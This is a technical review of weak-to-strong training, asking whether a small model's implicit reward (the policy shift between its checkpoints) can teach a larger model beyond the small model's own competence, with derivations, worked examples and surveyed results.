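# Can a Small Model's Implicit Reward Supervise a Larger Model Beyond the Small Model's Competence?

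## How a small model's training becomes a reward for a larger one

Weak-to-strong training uses a smaller or less capable language model to supervise a larger one. The obvious method is to train the large model on answers that the small model has written or marked. Since 2023, several research groups have tried another method. They take a small model that has already been aligned or trained by reinforcement learning, compare it with the checkpoint where that training started, and use the difference as a score for any text. A larger model, called the strong model or "student", then learns to produce text that scores well.

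Supervising a large model with a small one is appealing partly because small models are cheap to train. It is also relevant to AI safety, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. This setup lets researchers study a version of that problem today.

### Language models and three ways of training them

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response:

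π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A model is therefore a probability distribution over all the responses it could give, called a policy in the literature. A model writes by drawing tokens from this distribution one after another. The distribution can also be used to compute the probability of a response that something else wrote. Everything below depends on this second use, because it lets a small model score a solution that it could never have written.

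Pretraining on a large body of text produces the first such distribution, and developers then reshape it. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The model learns the task and its format by imitation.

Preference optimization starts from comparisons in which people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these choices to fit an explicit reward model, a separate model that scores responses, and then reinforces the responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which drops the separate model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

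Reinforcement learning with checkable answers suits mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The check gives one result for the whole solution, which may be thousands of tokens long, and doesn't show which steps were good.

### The implicit reward

Training on a reward usually balances two aims, a high reward and closeness to the reference model, the checkpoint from which training started. The standard objective, for a prompt x, is

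maximize over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y and E is the average over responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of each unit of it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying that price: the penalty keeps the model among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

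This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check that this is the optimum by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt. So the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

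Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The log-ratio on the right is the policy shift, Δ(y | x). It is the log-probability of a response under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference. The implicit reward is this same quantity used as a score. Computing Z(x) is infeasible for a real model because the sum runs over every possible text, but Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between them.

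An example with two possible responses illustrates the identity. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.8, the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.2 × e² = 1.478 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so Z is 2.278 and the optimal policy gives the right answer with probability 0.649. The policy shifts are log(0.649/0.2) = 1.177 and log(0.351/0.8) = −0.823. They differ by 2, and multiplying that by β gives 1, the original difference in reward.

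DPO runs this identity in one direction. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, on which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function that turns any number into a probability. Substituting the log-ratio for r cancels Z(x), and what remains is a loss that contains only the model in training and its reference:

loss = −log σ(β · Δ(preferred) − β · Δ(rejected))

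Fitting the policy therefore also fits a reward. Weak-to-strong methods use the identity in the opposite direction. They take a small model already trained by DPO or another method and compute a reward from its checkpoints from before and after that training.

The unknown constant for each prompt does not affect training, because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. But it means that Δ can only rank candidate answers, so it ranks one of them highest even if all of them are wrong. The scale is also uncertain, because the β of the small model's training cannot be recovered from the two checkpoints, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

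The identity returns the reward that the trainers used only if training reached the optimum for that reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely its own log-ratio. The method therefore applies widely, even to models trained without a reward, but the guarantee is weak because a badly trained model satisfies the same equation. The algebra establishes that Δ is a reward, but only experiments can show whether that reward still tracks correctness on a problem where the small model's training never produced a success.

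### A sum over tokens

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and Δ splits into one term for each token. Take a small model that answers "What is 6 × 7?" with three tokens:

| Token | Probability, reference model | Probability, trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 42 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
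| Whole response | 0.08 | 0.192 | +0.88 |

Now suppose the response ends in "48" instead, and training cut the probability of that token from 0.10 to 0.05. The token's term is −0.69, which brings the total to −0.92. The implicit reward is therefore 1.79 higher for the response ending in "42". Since exp(1.79) ≈ 6, training multiplied the ratio of the probability of "42" to that of "48" by six. The first two tokens don't affect this difference because both responses share them.

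The split is attractive for training largely because it turns a single verdict at the end of a response into a signal at every token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that for an optimally trained model, each term, multiplied by β, equals the reward for that token plus the change in value that the token brings. Value here means roughly the reward the model can still expect from that point on, less the penalty for leaving its reference. When the only reward is a check of the final answer, every term before the last reflects only a change in the small model's value. A step towards a solution that only a stronger model could finish therefore earns no credit when it occurs. Over the complete response, the changes in value cancel and leave the final reward minus a constant, so the sum makes up for the missing credit, provided that the small pair encodes the right verdict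 at the end.

### The target for the strong model

To pass the reward on, one solves the same objective again with two substitutions. The small model's Δ takes the place of the reward, and the strong model's own starting checkpoint takes the place of the reference. The solution is the target that all the methods share:

π_target(y | x) = π_strong,ref(y | x) · exp(k · Δ(y | x)) / Z′(x)

Z′(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. The shift multiplier k is the penalty β from the small model's training divided by the penalty chosen for the strong model. If Δ is the reward the small model was trained on, then at k = 1 the strong model ends up where direct training on that reward with the same penalty would have put it. A larger k amplifies the small model's change.

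The target multiplies the strong model's odds between two responses by exp(k × the difference in Δ). If the strong model starts at even odds between "42" and "48", the shift from the table moves it to 6 to 1 in favour of "42" at k = 1 and 36 to 1 at k = 2. Now suppose the small model's training had gone wrong and favoured "48" by the same factor, while the strong model began at 9 to 1 for "42", the right answer. The target would still favour "42" by 3 to 2 at k = 1, but at k = 2 it would favour "48" by 4 to 1. The larger k is, the stronger the strong model's initial preference for the right answer must be to overcome a mistaken shift.

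Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small fine-tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which city is correct. The small pretrained model gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to two cities. The ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the pretrained model's therefore favours places over years, but does not reliably favour the correct city. Applying this ratio to a large pretrained model that has learned the correct city, but not to follow the user's intent, produces the correct answer. Getting a model to use knowledge it already has in this way is called elicitation.

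Researchers have used the target both to guide the strong model as it writes and to train it. At each step of writing, Mitchell and colleagues multiply the strong model's next-token probabilities by the small pair's ratio and rescale. This only approximates the target, because the exact formula rescales once for the whole response. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds the small pair's difference in logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, to the strong model's logits. Averaged over five evaluations, a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. Results varied widely between evaluations. Toxic output fell from 67.4% to zero, matching the chat version, while accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, about halfway to the chat version's 51.8%. *Weak-to-Strong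 Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the strong model propose several continuations, keeps those with the highest running total of Δ, and repeats. It doesn't change the strong model's probabilities, and it works even when the models have different vocabularies. Training the strong model towards the target removes the need to run the small pair afterwards. Zhu, He and colleagues do this for chat in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), writing k as 1/γ, and Feng and colleagues do it for mathematics, writing k as 1/α.

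### Weak-to-strong generalization

The best-known test of whether a student model can outperform its supervisor used labels instead of implicit rewards. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and recorded its accuracy. They then had it label new examples and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. Finally, they fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels to measure what it could do with good supervision. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

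They summarized each trial by the performance gap recovered, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would get a PGR of 0.

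Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median recovery for the largest student with the smallest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could reach 40% or more with supervisors closer to the student in size. Recovery was lowest in reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With the round numbers above, a student that recovers 10% of the gap scores 62%, compared with 70% for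 one that recovers half.

The weak result was on ranking responses, the task most like what an implicit reward has to do, but it does not carry over directly. The student in that experiment learned to judge responses from labels that contained all the supervisor's errors, and Burns and colleagues did not train a chatbot on its judgments. An implicit reward subtracts what the small model already preferred before its training, which may remove some of its errors. The good results also call for caution. Burns and colleagues expected weak labels to work by eliciting what the strong model already knew, and they warned that pretraining on human text may have made that knowledge unusually easy to elicit. Later studies have repeated the set-up with open-weight models. One of them, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), relates the student's gains to how far its knowledge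 differs from the supervisor's.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the work, described the strong model as "generalizing correctly even to hard problems where the small model failed". A student with higher accuracy than its supervisor must be right on some items that the supervisor got wrong, but the supervisor's labels may only have indicated the task on those items. The same doubt can be stated more precisely for implicit rewards. A strong model that improves under a small model's Δ may have picked up surface habits of length, tone and refusal, or general ways of working, such as checking a step, that help a more capable model more. Or Δ may have ranked right answers above wrong ones on problems that the small model could neither solve nor assess by any other means. Only in that last case would the small model's reward have supervised the strong model beyond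 the small model's competence, and the question is whether this ever happens.

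## What "beyond the small model's competence" can mean

A small model may be unable to write a correct solution to a problem, or unable to recognize one. In either case, its reward could in principle still help a stronger model.

### Generating and judging

Generating competence is how often the small model produces a correct answer. Researchers measure it by sampling many solutions to each problem and counting the correct ones. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) used 32 solutions per problem from one model to sort graduate-level physics questions into four difficulty bins, then compared the accuracy of a verifier (a model that checks solutions) across the bins. Even if all 32 solutions to a problem are wrong, the model's true success rate could be as high as 9% at 95% confidence, so a claim that it never solves the problem needs far more samples.

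Judging competence is how often the implicit reward ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, measured by comparing the Δ of the two answers in each pair. A rate of 50% is chance, and anything lower means the reward is misleading. The pairs should come from the strong model, because its mistakes are the ones the reward has to detect. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a stricter definition: a reward model is a verifier only if it scores every correct response above every incorrect one by a fixed margin. One could also ask the small model whether an answer is right, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, one model's F1 score at finding errors in olympiad solutions ranged from 40 to 65 across three prompts.

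People can judge novels they could not write and check sudokus they could not solve. Similarly, an implicit reward can favor correct answers that the small model would rarely produce. If training raises the probability of a correct proof from one in a million to three in a million and halves the probability of a typical wrong proof, Δ ranks the correct proof higher, although the small model would almost never write it. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a related result for on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own text token by token. Neither the teacher's pass rate nor a problem's difficulty was enough to determine whether the problem was useful for training, even when the teacher could rarely solve it.

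A short calculation shows why supervision beyond judging competence is the hard claim. Let p be the strong model's accuracy on one prompt under the target π_target, with shift multiplier k. Differentiating with respect to k gives

dp/dk = p(1 − p) · (mean Δ of right answers − mean Δ of wrong answers)

where both means run over the strong model's own answers at that k. If Δ has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, the difference is zero and accuracy stays where it was, however large k is. The reward cannot improve the strong model on a problem by way of information it doesn't have about that problem. Any gain there must come from training on other prompts. This can happen, because all prompts share the same weights, and what the strong model learns on problems that the small model can judge may carry over to the rest.

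### Four things a policy shift might teach

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a common view, a model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that supporters and critics of the hypothesis talk past each other because they leave "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. It is safer to define what a shift teaches by two observable things: what the small model must know and how the strong model improves.

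To teach surface habits, the small model's implicit reward only has to reflect what kind of response its trainers liked. The strong model then changes the length, format and tone of its responses, or refuses more often. Readers may prefer the result, but accuracy stays the same, except where bad formatting had lowered the score, for instance because a grading program could not find the final answer. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested what such habits can achieve by giving a base model only the superficial part of an aligned model's training. That was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but a gap with the aligned model remained on arithmetic word problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

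Reasoning habits require more of the small model, which must have learned that checking a step or trying another route tends to help, though it need not carry out the check well. The strong model's accuracy should rise most on problems where it has the skill to benefit from the habit. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) fine-tuned models on a few examples of verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models improved substantially even when the example solutions were wrong, as long as those solutions showed the habits, which is evidence that habits can be separated from correct content. The examples came from a single arithmetic game, Countdown, so the finding may not hold as well elsewhere.

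A shift might also teach the strong model which of its existing answers to give. For example, its training data probably includes both the claim that people use only 10% of their brains and the fact that this is a myth. To teach it to choose the truth, the small model must favour truth over popular falsehood on some questions whose answers the small model has learned, though this question need not be one of them. The strong model should then become more truthful on questions whose answers it has learned, including those the small model would get wrong, but it should not improve where neither model has learned the answer.

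*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) shows how much of this can happen without a supervisor. Its algorithm searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. On TruthfulQA, this matched training on correct labels. On guessing the sex of a blog's author, it again matched correct labels, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for human annotators. Accuracy was no better than chance on a task designed to make the algorithm fail, in which the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. So a supervisor that teaches this kind of choice contributes by indicating which of the strong model's concepts the trainers care about.

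Finally, a shift might teach correct judgement of content. This requires the small model to tell whether a particular step or fact is right. If it does, the strong model should improve even on problems where it could not have picked out the right answer itself with the best prompt. Its accuracy should also closely follow the small model's rankings, rising where Δ favours the right answer and falling where Δ favours a wrong one.

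### Three hard cases

A coach who cannot do the sums can still teach pupils to check their work. Similarly, a small model could teach a larger one a reasoning habit whose benefit depends on the larger model's own ability. Suppose the small model starts with 20% of its answers right and fixes 5% of its errors when it checks, while the larger model starts with 70% right and fixes half its errors. If checking never spoils a right answer, it raises the small model's accuracy to 24% and the larger model's to 85%.

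This case also exposes a flaw in the simplest measure of judging competence, which is how often a reward ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Suppose the strong model checks half of its answers, and 85% of the checked answers are right, compared with 70% of the others. A reward that favours only checks would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 61% of the time, with ties broken at random. That score would suggest some competence at arithmetic. Testing for that competence requires comparing right and wrong answers that are alike in length, format and number of checks. On these matched pairs, this reward's score falls to 50%.

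Suppose a small model has learned to refuse requests containing alarming words, and it receives a harmful request in technical language it can't interpret. Its training gives Δ no tendency to favour refusal here, and Δ may well favour compliance because the training also rewarded helpful answers. Training a strong model on this request would then push it towards compliance. A strong model trained only on the alarming requests might copy the surface habit of reacting to words. Or it might learn to refuse dangerous requests, including the technical one, which is a choice among responses it could already give. A harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, helps distinguish these two outcomes, because a model that has learned only the words will tend to refuse it.

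The last case is a student that beats its supervisor only because it was already better. Say the small model scores 40%, the strong model 60% before training and 61% after, and a strong model trained on correct labels 80%. The performance gap recovered is 21/40, or 53%, even though training improved the strong model by only 1 point out of a possible 20. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) chose the untrained strong model as their baseline because they found that it could greatly outperform a trained weaker one. Even this baseline can overstate the supervisor's contribution. Wen and colleagues found that pretrained models often scored near chance on questions asked without examples, although the models had the knowledge to do far better, so almost any hint about the task would have produced a large gain.

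### Two standards for success

The usual standard is whether the strong model can outperform its supervisor, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) frames the question this way. This standard is easy to measure with a test set and excludes mere copying. It also has practical value, because a student better than any available teacher is worth having.

But a student can beat its supervisor without knowing anything more. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses linear regression in which teacher and student choose from the same class of functions, and finds that the number of teacher-labelled examples alone can put the student ahead. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) lists another explanation, in which the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for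 linear students under squared error. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie within the patterns the student can represent. Outperformance may therefore depend on how the supervisor's errors relate to the student's, and it may not survive a change of data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed, the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors.

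Under a more demanding standard, the strong model must improve over its untrained state on items the supervisor cannot judge, meaning items on which the implicit reward is at chance on matched pairs. This situation matters most for safety. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) draws a corresponding distinction in weak supervision between correcting a supervisor's wrong labels and extending beyond the region its supervision covers.

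This standard may credit the supervisor with work the student did, as with the coach. Another problem is that researchers can apply it only where they have correct answers from another source. Li and Cai prove that this second problem is unavoidable in their setting. They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data, and the same supervisor produces a student better than itself in one and worse than itself in the other. The more demanding standard is still the relevant one, because outperformance on items the supervisor can judge does not show whether supervision works beyond the supervisor's competence.

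| What the shift teaches | Does the student outperform the supervisor? | Does it improve on items the supervisor cannot judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface habits | Usually only if it was already better | No, apart from marks lost to format |
| Reasoning habits | Yes, if it has more skill | Yes, where it has the skill to use them |
| Which existing answer to give | Yes, if it knows more | Yes, if the choice carries over |
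| Judgement of content | Yes, when added to its own skill | No |

The last entry follows from the definitions, because where the small model's reward cannot tell right from wrong, it has no correct judgement of content to pass on, even though that is the most substantial thing a supervisor could teach. On a weaker reading, the answer could be yes. The small model might fail to solve a problem, and fail to recognize the solution when asked, while its Δ still ranked the solution first on matched pairs. Comparing two checkpoints would then reveal a judgement that neither could give in any other way. That would be the most surprising result and the clearest case of supervision beyond the small model's competence.

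### Easy-to-hard generalization

Work on easy-to-hard generalization has studied carry-over for longer and in simpler conditions, where the supervisor gives correct supervision on easy items and none on hard ones. A weak supervisor also scores the hard items, often wrongly, and these wrong scores do damage that missing scores would not.

Hase and colleagues tested models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. They reported

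supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

with each term standing for accuracy on the hard questions. Their main model was the base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the tasks ran from primary-school science to college-level science and mathematics. Usually they put eight or ten examples in the prompt; in other trials they trained on 160. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. For college questions, the figure was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues concluded that easy data elicits knowledge the model already has. They also tried trivially simple examples in the right format, and found that format alone did not account for the results. The measure is a ratio, however, so easy data can recover nearly all of a gap that was small to begin with.

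In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that judge solutions generalize to harder problems better than models that write them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, and trained explicit reward models as judges on levels 1 to 3 only. At every level, they used the judges' scores to weight a vote among many sampled solutions. This improved on a plain majority vote, and by more on the harder levels. A judge with 7 billion parameters could help a solver with 34 billion, so a smaller model was supervising a larger one's output. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter solver and its judge reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test.

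Training against the judges raised accuracy much less on hard problems than on easy ones. In one series with a 7-billion-parameter solver, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. Training on easy questions with checked answers had already raised accuracy on levels 4 and 5 to 14.1%. Adding hard questions, together with the judge's scores for individual steps, added the last 0.8 points, which is two problems if the test had about 260 hard problems, as the overall percentages imply.

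Later results are less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) argues that human ratings of difficulty had obscured how well training generalizes. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing in which the probability that a model answers an item correctly is σ(ability − difficulty). The estimates agreed poorly with grade levels and other human measures. They then divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty bins, fine-tuned on one bin at a time and tested on the others. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. Difficulty estimated from models' answers is the better measure for this report, because its question depends on which problems the small model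 fails to solve.

The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, on models that already followed instructions and so had less untapped ability for training to elicit. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning helped most. Similarly, in *MetaLint* (2025), a study of programs that flag bad coding practice, fine-tuning on easy rules lowered one model's performance on hard rules, and DPO then encouraged generalization. These results are mildly encouraging because implicit rewards usually come from preference optimization or reinforcement learning. But in the planning study, the gains were close to zero or negative when the same procedure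 appeared in a different representation.

Another response is to score the hard items anyway. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a language model, without reference answers, to judge answers that are hard to check with a program. The model trained this way scored 43.4, against 39.6 for one trained with program-checked answers on easier-to-check problems. But a language model may easily judge some answers that a program can't check, such as an unusual algebraic expression.

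The feature that carries over may also be something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn from easy labels and methods that use no labels. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning instead. They were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, but a strong model that learns from Δ on easy problems faces the same ambiguity, because several features may match correctness on those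 problems but not on harder ones.

*Trust Functions* (2026) brings weak-to-strong training closer to the easy-to-hard case by filtering the weak teacher's labels. A small network uses the teacher's internal activations to predict which labels are right, and discards the rest. Training on the remaining labels matched, and sometimes exceeded, training on correct labels in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. An implicit reward has no such filter. The size of a difference in Δ reflects how far training moved the small model, not necessarily how likely the ranking is to be right.

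## The argument that the difference between two checkpoints teaches more than either

Training a strong model on a small model's policy shift uses the difference between the small model's checkpoints before and after its own training. This difference can point towards better answers even if both checkpoints are poor examples to imitate. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still measures a change in weight correctly, because both readings contain the same error.

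The argument for this has four premises:

1. The trained small model is the optimum of a reward with a KL penalty, so its shift equals that reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt.
2. The shift still tracks that reward on responses that the strong model writes.
3. Subtracting the reference removes the small model's deficits.
4. A stronger model that optimizes the same reward gets more from it.

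### From the trained model back to its reward

Feng and colleagues call the shift "mathematically equivalent to the reward that trained the weak model". That is true if the small model's training included a KL penalty and reached the optimum. But training usually stops earlier, and they set the KL coefficient to 0 for the small teachers they trained themselves. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so the log-ratio of every other response would be minus infinity. A usable small model is far from that optimum, so the equivalence doesn't directly apply to it.

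One reply is that stopping early can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales. After T updates the multiplier is exp(ηTr), which gives exactly the penalized optimum for β = 1/(ηT).

Real training is less even. Feng and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each problem several times, eight in their runs, and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the problem contributes nothing. Simpler algorithms are uneven too. In a model with a separate adjustable score for each response, an ordinary gradient step moves each score in proportion to the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. The score of a right answer that the small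 model gives once in five attempts therefore moves 200,000 times as far as the score of one it gives once in a million. In a real language model, all responses share the same weights, so the shift in a rare right answer's probability mostly reflects how training on other responses changed those weights.

Another reply is to treat the small teacher as the optimum of "some latent reward", as Feng and colleagues do, though that may not be the reward the trainers used. The method can still work. In an experiment on writing summaries of a set length, Zhu and colleagues computed the shift from a pretrained model to one trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Part of that shift came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, yet the strong model learned the target length about as well as with direct reinforcement learning. The objection therefore gives little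 reason to doubt that the method works, but it weakens the claim that the strong model receives the reward the trainers chose.

### Responses the small model would not write

*W2S-AlignTree* (2025), a method that uses a small pair to guide a strong model's search for responses, offers a proof that the shift tracks the right reward for the strong model. It assumes that the small reference's probabilities are proportional to those of the strong reference raised to some power c. It also assumes that the aligned small model's probabilities are proportional to those of the ideal strong model raised to the same power. Dividing one by the other gives

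Δ(y | x) = c · log[π_strong,opt(y | x) / π_strong,ref(y | x)] + constant

and the logarithm on the right is the strong model's true reward divided by its β, up to a constant. The algebra is correct, but the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. Raising probabilities to a positive power does not change their order, so the aligned small model would already have to rank every pair of responses as the ideal strong model does. *W2S-AlignTree* concedes that real models may not satisfy the assumptions perfectly. A weaker assumption is enough, because both small checkpoints can misjudge a response as long as they make the same error, which then cancels.

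The log-ratio is also less reliable on text that neither small checkpoint would write. If the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it three in a million, the token's log-ratio is +1.10, the same as for a rise from 20% to 60%. The rise to 60% is probably an effect of the reward, but the rise to three in a million could easily be an accident.

Feng and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They try to keep the strong model where the log-ratio is informative by penalizing departures from its starting checkpoint, training on only the first 2,048 tokens of each response, and scoring only the strong model's 16 most likely next tokens. These measures keep the text likely under the strong model, but it can still fall outside the small pair's training distribution. The accuracy of implicit rewards on such responses therefore has to be measured,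 because no derivation can settle it.

### Which deficits cancel

Subtracting the earlier checkpoint from the later one helps in some cases. Suppose a small model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, and training changes these figures to 50% and 20%. Both checkpoints prefer the wrong answer, so a strong model that imitated either one would learn the mistake. But training doubled the probability of the right answer and reduced that of the wrong one by a sixth, which multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by 2.4. Applying this shift to a strong model that starts at even odds would bring it to 2.4 to 1 in favour of the right answer, whereas imitating the trained small model would bring it to 2.5 to 1 against. Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast in mathematics, where a stronger student got worse by imitating a small model but improved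 by learning from the same model's shift.

However, subtraction removes only errors that stay the same during training, and a small model's limits also affect what it learns. Suppose a problem can be attacked with a quick estimate or a full derivation, and the reward is 1 for a right answer. The small model gets 30% of its estimates right but only 10% of its derivations, because it makes mistakes in long calculations, so training will teach it to estimate. A strong model that gets 40% of its estimates and 80% of its derivations right should learn to derive instead. Subtracting the reference doesn't remove the small model's preference for estimates, because that preference arose during training.

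In theory, the whole-response score corrects for this. If the small model starts with no preference between the two methods and trains to the optimum with β = 0.5, the tokens that choose a derivation have a log-ratio of −0.33, and those that choose an estimate have +0.25. But the later tokens of a correct derivation have a larger total than those of a correct estimate, so both solutions have the same Δ of 1.18. Judged on complete solutions, the strong model would raise its share of derivations from 50% to 63% at k = 1.

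Feng and colleagues' training procedure lacks this correction. To reduce noise, they credit each token only with its own log-ratio and ignore those of later tokens. In the example, the choice of method would then depend only on the −0.33 and the +0.25, and the strong model's share of derivations would fall to 36%. If nothing else changed, its accuracy would drop from 60% to 54%. The small model's limits can therefore make the strong model less accurate by changing which method it chooses, even when the reward is perfect.

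### Getting more from the same reward

A model that knows more correct answers gains more from a reward for giving them, so a strong model could gain more from the small model's reward than the small model did. Zhu and colleagues report gains of this kind in chat and call them amplification. They suggest that the small model's size kept it from aligning well, but say their study doesn't explain the effect.

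The objection is that a stronger model also has more ways to score well without being right. Where the reward is wrong, better optimization makes the result worse. Feng and colleagues observed that a higher average log-ratio went with better results for some pairs of teacher and student and worse results for others. The usual reply is to limit how far the strong model can move by choosing a small shift multiplier k in the target.

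### Three cases for the strong model's odds

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, dividing one target by the other cancels Z′(x) and gives the rule behind the earlier example of "42" and "48":

π_target(a) / π_target(b) = [π_strong,ref(a) / π_strong,ref(b)] · exp(k[Δ(a) − Δ(b)])

The exponential factor depends only on the small pair and k. Suppose a is right, b is wrong, and the strong model starts with 3 to 1 odds for a. The table gives the new odds for three values of the difference in Δ.

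| Δ(right) − Δ(wrong) | k = 0.4 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (favours the right answer) | 3.7 : 1 | 4.9 : 1 | 8.2 : 1 | 445 : 1 |
| 0 (silent) | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 3 : 1 |
| −0.5 (favours the wrong answer) | 2.5 : 1 | 1.8 : 1 | 1.1 : 1 | 0.02 : 1 |

This target is attractive because the strong model can use the small model's guidance where there is some and rely on its own knowledge elsewhere. If the shift between the small model's checkpoints is zero, the odds stay at 3 to 1 for any k. If the strong model instead imitated the small model on a question the small model knows nothing about, it would replace its own knowledge with a guess.

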